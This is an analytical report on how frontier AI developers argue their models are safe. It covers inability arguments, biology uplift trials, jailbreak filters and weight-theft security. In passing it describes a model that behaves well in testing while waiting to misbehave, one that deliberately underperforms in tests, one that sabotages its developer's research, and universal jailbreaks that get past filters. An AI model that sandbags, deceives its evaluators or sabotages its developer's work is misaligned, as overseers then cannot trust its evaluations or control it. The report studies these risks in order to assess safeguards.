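# What frontier AI developers say about their ability to show that their models are safe

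## What a safety case is and what developers have promised to argue

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published policies for handling models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that could work against the people running them. In these policies and in related reports and essays, they also say how well they can show that a model is safe. The standard way to show this in older industries is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

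A nuclear operator, for example, has to persuade a regulator that a reactor is safe before starting it. The objective might be to keep the yearly chance of a meltdown below some very small figure. The argument might be that the core melts only if cooling fails, that cooling fails only if the main pumps, the backup pumps and the emergency water supply all stop, and that this happens less often than the limit allows. Pump tests and failure records are the evidence. The scope is this reactor with this fuel at this power, so an operator who changes the fuel has to argue the case again. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the same four parts (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope) to AI.

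Reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A safety case has to show that the system is safe, not only that the developer followed good practice, such as testing it with the best available methods. The approach spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics came to doubt that fixed design rules made developers examine the safety of a whole system. Some critics think safety cases produce false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do.

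AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, whereas a reactor's designers choose its parts and know what each one is for. A model may do poorly only because it was tested badly. In an October 2024 entry in its online log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It also admitted that it could not confidently predict how much margin its tests left for further growth in ability, though it judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

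A model's abilities can also grow after release, as users connect it to tools or find better ways to prompt it. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer adds a margin for a year of such improvements and some further training, and has to write a new case once the model's gains exceed the margin.

### Three claims a case can rest on

An AI model can cause a catastrophe only if it has a dangerous ability and a person, or the model itself, uses it. So a developer can claim that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards will stop people who try to misuse or steal it, or that the model will not itself act harmfully. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail what a developer would need to show to support each claim.

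In what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, developers try to show that a model is too weak to cause a disaster. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the ways users or the model could cause the disaster if nothing restrained them. The red team then devises proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. Developers fine-tune the model on the tasks, which means giving it extra training aimed at them, and check that it still fails. The argument works only if the extra training brought out whatever ability was there, the model stays unable for as long as people use it, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition could be difficult to justify.

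Once a model has the ability, the developer has to base its argument on the safeguards around the model. The procedure is much the same, except that the red team now attacks the model with its filters, monitoring and access limits in place. People can get around these safeguards in two ways. They can either write prompts that get past the filters, which is called a jailbreak, or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without filters. Clymer and colleagues call this type of argument "control", and they include measures against a misbehaving model as well as against misbehaving people.

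The claim that a model will not itself act harmfully rests mostly on evidence about its behaviour. The developer tests the model in many circumstances, finds that it behaves as intended wherever the tests are reliable, and argues that it will continue to do so. This argument can fail if real use brings situations that the testers never tried, or if inputs too rare to appear in testing come up among real users. A model could also behave well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling this out will take fundamental research advances.

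They also expect developers to lean on these claims in roughly this order as models improve, and eventually to add a fourth, deference, in which trusted AI systems vouch for other AI systems. That claim depends on having already shown that the AI advisers are trustworthy, so it doesn't get around the difficulty. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction: its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of the company's misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. (Misalignment means a model's pursuing aims, or taking actions, that its developer did not intend.)

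### How strong is a strong argument?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each level of dangerous ability, but it attaches no probability to the phrase. Researchers have proposed figures, but only as illustrations. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use, while Buhl and colleagues' sample case allows less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the period of use is a year, the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000.

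Even a modest standard is demanding once a case has several parts. Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to design a new pathogen, that safeguards keep criminals away from its hacking skills, and that it will not sabotage the company's own research. Each claim closes off a different route to catastrophe, so the case needs all three. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each, and the claims are independent, then confidence in the whole is

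0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86%. That leaves roughly one chance in seven that the case has a hole somewhere. This isn't a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe, since someone or something still has to go through the hole. But a reviewer who wants 95% confidence in the whole case needs about 98.3% in each claim, and one who wants 99.9% needs about 99.97%.

When a safety case needs all three claims to be true and each has 95% confidence, confidence in the whole lies between 85% and 95% however the claims are related, so their independence makes only a modest difference. Independence matters much more when any one of the claims would be enough. Three independent claims at 95% would all be false only once in 8,000 cases. But a model that deliberately underperforms in tests could undermine both the evidence that it is weak and the evidence that it is well behaved, and then having both claims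 would add little confidence.

### What the frameworks ask for

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which protections. It applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that following a framework doesn't amount to a safety case, because the developer would also have to justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model just below one of its thresholds is safe enough to release.

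In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an AI safety organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections apply. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 framework and, for the other eight developers, the versions METR listed in December 2025, some of which may have changed since.

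| Developer | Framework | Version and date | Wording on what a dangerous model calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | a "strong argument" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, listed December 2025 | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, listed December 2025 | "mitigation measures", without which risk may be "heightened" |
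| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | listed December 2025 | a halt if the risk "cannot be mitigated" |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | listed December 2025 | "appropriate mitigations" |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | listed December 2025 | "appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | listed December 2025 | "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" |
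| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | listed December 2025 | "substantially enhanced safeguards" |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | listed December 2025 | "strong mitigations" |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA make up the twelve. Most of the phrases in the table name safeguards and add an adjective for how good they must be. A company could meet a standard like "appropriate safeguards" without ever writing down why the safeguards suffice, and that written reasoning is what a safety case consists of. (OpenAI moved closer to the idea in September 2026, with guidelines under which it plans to require safety cases before training.)

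Anthropic does ask for an argument, but the phrase appears in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It also concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ a lot from another's. To address this, it would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

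### Five kinds of statement

Developers make five kinds of statements about their safety arguments. These statements are easy to confuse, partly because a company sometimes puts two kinds in one sentence.

The kind of statement closest to an actual safety case is a claim that the developer has already made the case. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic builds its argument about misalignment from eight numbered claims, one of which is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Outsiders can examine the support for such a claim and dispute it.

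Next to the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic writes, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column", which is the column with the strong argument. This is a forecast of the company's own performance, so Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if it fell short. The wording also weakens as the stakes rise. Anthropic has a similar sentence for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings but none for novel weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

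Aspirations are goals that a company sets for itself and may miss. Anthropic lists its own in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal", the company wrote in February 2026, with a target date of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by its own assessment, the company met the goal in October.

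Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make the strong argument, but only if it has, or is about to have, a model past its AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the condition concerned safeguards, whatever competitors did. OpenAI's and Meta's promises also depend on the model and its safeguards. In the framework that METR quotes, for example, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at its "High" capability level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks.

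Finally, developers sometimes admit what they cannot do. In the clearest example, Anthropic says that it expects to lead the industry, then adds in the same sentence that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Quoting only the first half of that sentence makes the company sound much more confident than it is.

### Who is speaking, and what it binds

A company policy states the company's own position, usually with approval from its leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy binds Anthropic until the board changes it, which it did five times between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, called it a "voluntary framework", and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic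 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That reading seems right for the safety standards but perhaps too harsh for the procedures, since Anthropic commits to a Risk Report every three to six months and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own process.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But Anthropic addresses that law in separate compliance documents, so it isn't clear that violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would break the law.

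System cards, which developers publish when they release a model, and Risk Reports record what a company judged to be true on a given date. They contain fewer promises about the future, although Anthropic has committed to keep its practices in line with the protections described in its Risk Reports or report any changes.

Securities filings are a newer source, and because they are written for investors, companies have reason to spell out in them what could go wrong. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026), Anthropic gave that warning as it prepared to go public. The apparent answer to a question can depend on which document one reads. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two Anthropic documents from November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company did not consider that model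 to have met the threshold for automating AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing dated the next day, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner thinks both can be true, and that seems correct. The difference still matters because, under version 3.4, the duty to obtain outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report applies only if the report covers a model past that threshold.

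An executive's essay carries its author's authority but commits the company to very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't specify a test for that belief or name anyone else who would apply one. But essays can also announce real decisions, and in this one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei disclosed a pause in the general release of new frontier models and a six-week delay to the next training run. He describes such steps as voluntary ones that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time".

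Employees' posts don't bind the company, but they can explain its reasoning more openly than an official document does. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued publicly for the 2026 rewrite. According to thezvi, he considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it made those commitments, so his posts are better evidence of why the company changed its approach than of what it originally meant to promise.

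## Arguing that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe

In the early years of frontier safety policies, developers seldom had to show that their safeguards worked, because they could argue that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers largely relied on such inability arguments, sometimes without spelling them out. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the same reliance. These arguments are appealing because jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if a model can't help an attacker even with its safeguards removed.

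### How the argument runs

Goemans and colleagues work through an example about cyberattacks. The developer first chooses a threat, defined by an attacker, a method and a target. For instance, a person without technical training might use the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the threats that require the least skill, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

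The developer then needs tasks that stand in for the real attack. For software flaws, the usual choice is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The developer has to argue that a model that fails these exercises would also fail at a real attack. It then tests the model, both alone and with a novice using it, and compares the results with what someone at the next skill level can do (in the example, a "cybersecurity apprentice"). If the model doesn't raise the novice to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that this threat poses no unacceptable risk. It repeats this for the other threats and argues that the list of threats has no important gaps.

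No list can cover kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new attacks after release and revising the safety case if any appear. That may be sensible, but it isn't really an inability argument any more, since it depends on detecting new attacks in time.

A model's failure at a dangerous task is also weaker evidence than its success, because the testers may just not have found a way to get it to succeed. Clymer and colleagues admit that the extra training they recommend can miss abilities too, since it might contain too few examples or teach one way of doing a task when the model could have managed it in another. They therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that it fails most of those as well.

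Before February 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set four requirements for showing that a model was below a capability threshold. First, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats and had left out none that carried substantial risk. Second, it had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Third, it had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from a version of the model without safety training. Fourth, it had to make an informal forecast of whether more training or better techniques would raise the test scores before the next round of tests. Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and make the decision in about a month. If it couldn't meet the requirements, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold.

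Clymer and colleagues thought that an inability argument could be strong enough to support a safety case on its own, but they rated it weak for more capable models. They reasoned that a model able to do half of all economically valuable cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills too. Biology was the first area where Anthropic could no longer rely on the argument.

### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

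When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low" for any particular model, but the test results weren't a strong argument that the risks were high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and attributed it to the science of model evaluation, which it thinks is too undeveloped to settle such questions.

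The admission concerns how much a model could help an attacker without safeguards. In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic still rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", because that rating also counts the safeguards. For its strongest models, Anthropic had therefore begun to rely on filters and security instead of the models' weakness to argue that the risk was low.

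The table gives some of that report's test results. Most are for Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The planning trial used the older Claude Opus 4, and the 0.89 on the virology tasks is from the higher-scoring Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Threat | Test | Result | Anthropic's point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Two-day trial of planning how to acquire a bioweapon | 2.53 times the score of people with only the internet | 2.8 times marks the threshold |
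| Known weapons | Two long virology tasks | 0.89 and 0.912 | 0.8 marks the threshold |
| Known weapons | Virology questions with images | 48.3% | Human experts score 22.1% |
| Novel weapons | Questions on creative biological engineering | 0.603 | People with PhDs score 0.14 |
| Novel weapons | Experts plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | 1.8 or more rules the danger out |
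| AI research | Suite of research engineering tasks | 0.613 | Above 0.6, Anthropic can't rule out a junior researcher's level |

The planning trial couldn't show with any confidence that Opus 4 was below the safety threshold. The group with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and the threshold was 2.8 times. But the internet-only group scored 25%, so the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the range for the group with Claude (63%, plus or minus 13 points). It is somewhat reassuring that every participant made critical errors that would have ruined the plan.

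Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42%, plus or minus 11, and even the top of that range is only about 2.1 times the internet-only score. Anthropic still argues that this model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and keeps it under lighter safeguards. But Claude Haiku 4.5, also under the lighter safeguards, came close to the threshold on one virology task, scoring 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8.

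Anthropic didn't repeat the planning trial with Opus 4.6. It now reserves such expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where the result could decide which safeguards apply. That is a reasonable use of money, but it means the company has no controlled measurement of how much its best model would help someone make a known weapon.

Anthropic gives three reasons why even very high scores wouldn't settle whether a model could cause a catastrophe. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, it has to test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is hands-on skill that is hard to write down. A model might explain a laboratory procedure perfectly, for example, and the person following it might still be unable to keep the cells alive. Measuring how much this matters requires testing novices in a laboratory.

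### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

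Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

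Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). This null result is weak evidence because so few people in either group succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

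The smaller measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps. They also pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, which suggests that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They take this to mean that the average help was modest and that a very large effect is unlikely.

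It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the models and how much from the people using them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which newer models may get right. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may well get better at using AI even if the models stay the same. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together, which the trial did not include. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

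In its February announcement, Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, but it didn't name the trial. It probably meant this one. Hong and colleagues dated their paper six days before the announcement, received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic consults other companies, and thanked four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations. They also thanked staff at several of Anthropic's competitors, and none of this confirms that Anthropic meant their trial.

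Anthropic complained that studies like this take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This happened with the trial, which began with models such as Claude Opus 4. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. In a post for METR (2026), a member of the trial team counts four frontier models that came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The eight weeks in the laboratory alone were about twice as long as version 2.2 ideally allowed for testing a model and reaching a decision.

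The same author points out that companies used to rule out biological risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on written tests. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, and a company typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The author therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the faster tests mean. This would work only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. It also means accepting a few months of unknown risk between trials.

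The trial shifted opinion, but it did not clearly restore the argument that the models are too weak. According to METR, several people revised their estimates of the risk somewhat downwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged once respondents had seen the result and one another's forecasts. The respondents also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. But this trial provides little evidence about models released since, and none about how much AI helps trained biologists. Anthropic could have presented the results as good news about its models, but it called them ambiguous, which seems right.

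### Precautionary designations

A developer that can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability can treat the model as if it does. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It called this "a precautionary decision" because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. A footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had allowed for a "substantial period" in which Anthropic could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic was still in that period and had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors.

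OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology. It did the same in cybersecurity for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

The decision about GPT-6 Astra concerned the higher of OpenAI's two levels, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It said publicly that it "cannot rule out" this level. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools and applied its strictest security controls to work on the model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

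Uncertainty about hacking may be quicker to resolve than uncertainty about biology because hacking tests are closer to real attacks. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has done most of what it would do in a real attack. Tests that ask virology questions leave out the months of laboratory work that the model would still have to guide a person through.

A precautionary designation lets a developer act without first proving that its model is dangerous. But Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. When it treats a threshold as reached only because it can't rule the danger out, it has what it calls "a weak external case".

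This precautionary approach also gets harder to use as models improve. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could apply ASL-3 safeguards without first arguing that a model was too weak to need them, but it still had to argue that the model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards. It couldn't simply apply those as a precaution too, because it had left them largely undefined.

### Thresholds that Anthropic says it has not reached

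Anthropic still relies on the inability argument for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February, it rated this risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", because it judged that its models' capabilities were limited. It hadn't yet extended its strongest filters to all the uses that might be relevant to such weapons, partly because doing so could obstruct beneficial research.

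The automated tests no longer offer much support for the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Opus 4.6 scored more than four times as high as people with PhDs on the creative engineering questions, though Anthropic considers those questions a weak signal. It also passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three of them.

The reassuring evidence comes from tests that involve experts. In the virus reconstruction trial, experts' plans contained three times the number of critical failures that Anthropic requires to rule the danger out. Specialists who spent two days with the model found it useful for searching the literature and producing ideas quickly, but said it invented citations, agreed too readily, and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. The case therefore depends on a few specialists' impressions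 that the model has poor judgement, a weakness that might quickly disappear in a better model.

Anthropic also concedes that it has "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the help that would matter most to an attacker. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had required a compelling case on this point before the company could conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, though version 3.0 had replaced it by the time of this concession. Without these threat models, it is hard to know whether the tasks the model fails are the ones that would stop an attacker.

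Some of the model's weakness is deliberate. Anthropic removed certain material from the training data, which lowered the model's scores somewhat. It thinks a sophisticated attacker who obtained the weights could plausibly undo this with further training. The inability argument therefore depends partly on nobody stealing the weights, although its main attraction was that it didn't have to rely on safeguards.

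By June 2026, Anthropic's wording had become more alarming. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true, because the threshold is for help towards weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes, and a model could speed up a capable team's work considerably without giving that much help. But the judgement now depends on how much help the model gives. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1, and again relied heavily on experts who found the model's ideas and strategic judgement inadequate.

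In February, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Opus 4.6 scored slightly too high for Anthropic to rule out, from the score alone, that it matched a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of work on the model's tools would more likely than not enable it to replace an entry-level colleague. None of them thought so. They said that it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic rated the risk as very low.

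The reasoning is that if a model can't replace one junior researcher, it can't replace a top-tier team. This is a persuasive argument against full automation but less so against dramatic acceleration, since a tool can speed up a team without replacing anybody on it. The same 16 people estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic also cited a fairly steady pace of improvement from model to model over the previous year, but it had "low confidence" in that estimate.

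The survey also covered only sixteen people, all employees of the company whose model they were judging. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the Risk Report from outside the company and issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. An outside reviewer can at least ask whether the survey and the scores support the rating.

As Zinner's comparison showed, Anthropic later declared this threshold met without finding that Mythos 5.2 had met it. An inability argument covers one model at a time, but many models and tools together can speed up a company's research. The company could therefore cross the threshold even if every model passed its own test.

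## Arguing that safeguards will stop misuse and theft

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous has to argue that its safeguards will stop both jailbreaks and theft of the weights. It needs a separate argument for each, because filters guard only against misuse by customers and network security guards only against theft.

Neither argument means much unless the developer specifies which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. Filters that stop a lone amateur may fail against a well-funded team of specialists, and security that keeps out criminal gangs may not keep out a major intelligence agency. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set separate ASL-3 standards for misuse and theft, and listed which thieves the safeguards did and did not have to stop.

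### Keeping users away from dangerous abilities

The misuse standard required Anthropic to show, by having testers attack the model, that real attackers would be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous information from it. Information counted as dangerous if it made someone much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools did.

The word "consistently" matters because making a weapon takes many answers. Suppose the filters miss one dangerous question in ten, and an attacker needs answers to ten such questions. If the attacker gets one try at each and the filters' mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is

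0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. A single jailbreak that works on every question (a "universal" jailbreak) raises that chance to nearly one, so a developer has much more to fear from these than from occasional slips. Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic therefore had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they made anyone much more dangerous.

The comparison with other tools is more problematic because the wording could include competitors' models. A model could then pass more easily as competitors' safeguards got worse.

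Anthropic also had to build several layers of defence and decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk stayed within the accepted range. For customers who may need a model with fewer filters, such as vaccine researchers, Anthropic had to show that vetting, monitoring and access controls would provide as much assurance as the filters did for everyone else.

Anthropic didn't specify how long the testers should spend or what result would count as a failure, because both depend partly on how quickly it can detect and fix a jailbreak. That is a fair reason, but the lack of a fixed standard left a lot to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also thought that a model might be unable to pass if its developer released the weights, since users could probably remove the safeguards with further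 training.

### Keeping thieves away from the weights

On theft, Anthropic's policy refers to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out. The last column of the table compares these levels with Anthropic's standards, though the match is approximate.

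| RAND level | Attacker it should usually stop | Nearest Anthropic standard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None; ASL-2 already goes further |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | ASL-2 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | ASL-3, except for insiders who can reach the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Recommended to the whole industry for the most dangerous models |
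| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None, though Anthropic thought in 2025 that it might need more than ASL-4 |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by powerful states and differ mainly in how hard the state tries. A company at SL4 should withstand the effort a state's hackers would put into an ordinary target. A company at SL5 should withstand a government that wants its model weights badly enough to commit its best people and a very large budget.

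Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was meant to protect model weights from activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many organisations without singling any out. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff working on security or closely related tasks. Their work would include encrypting the weights, limiting who could reach them, checking the software and hardware that Anthropic buys, and setting traps for intruders. Anthropic also planned to have independent experts test its defences.

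Anthropic didn't claim that its safeguards would stop theft by states that target it specifically, or by about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It reasoned that the model wouldn't make these attackers much more dangerous, and expected further testing to confirm this. So part of its argument about theft is an inability argument, which applies to attackers who are already very capable.

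The argument that a state would gain little by stealing a model gets weaker as models improve. Someone who steals the weights gets a model without safeguards, and by June 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without them could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### What Anthropic achieved with ASL-3

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it counted ASL-3 as a success. It wrote that the standard "did prove feasible" and that it had implemented the safeguards alone, at a reasonable cost. To comply, Anthropic had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that read users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also noted that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons.

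These are mostly claims about what Anthropic could build and afford, and they don't show how often attackers failed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also qualifies its forecast about known chemical and biological weapons, adding that the company "cannot make guarantees" when attackers continually adapt.

On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic had also made the theft standard easier to meet. According to the policy's changelog, the standard had until then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government or under pressure from one. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved.

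The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. An engineer with no talent for hacking would count as sophisticated if they could request an hour on a server that processes the weights, while a skilled hacker in the sales department without that access would count as a "basic" insider, whom Anthropic still had to stop. The change therefore meant that Anthropic no longer had to stop the employees best placed to take the weights.

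Anthropic had two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For the one on biological and other weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would get hold of an unfiltered model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It argued that employees added little to this risk because only a few of them could steal the weights. For the threshold on AI research, it worried that models would sabotage work inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

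The argument about weapons has a gap, because a single thief could put the weights online, and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without filters. Having few employees with access makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the model afterwards. Anthropic may well have been right that a jailbreak was the more likely route, which is a good reason to spend more on stopping jailbreaks but a weaker reason for excluding these insiders from the standard altogether.

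The argument about AI research is better, though it raises the question of why Anthropic still required ASL-3 security at that threshold. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its protections against the excluded insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. But it narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before applying it, so meeting that standard doesn't show that it could have met the earlier version.

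By February 2026, Anthropic had addressed these insiders again, this time in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe.

### Why Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined

Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In February 2026, it said this was intentional because the right safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away. It had hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about what those models could do.

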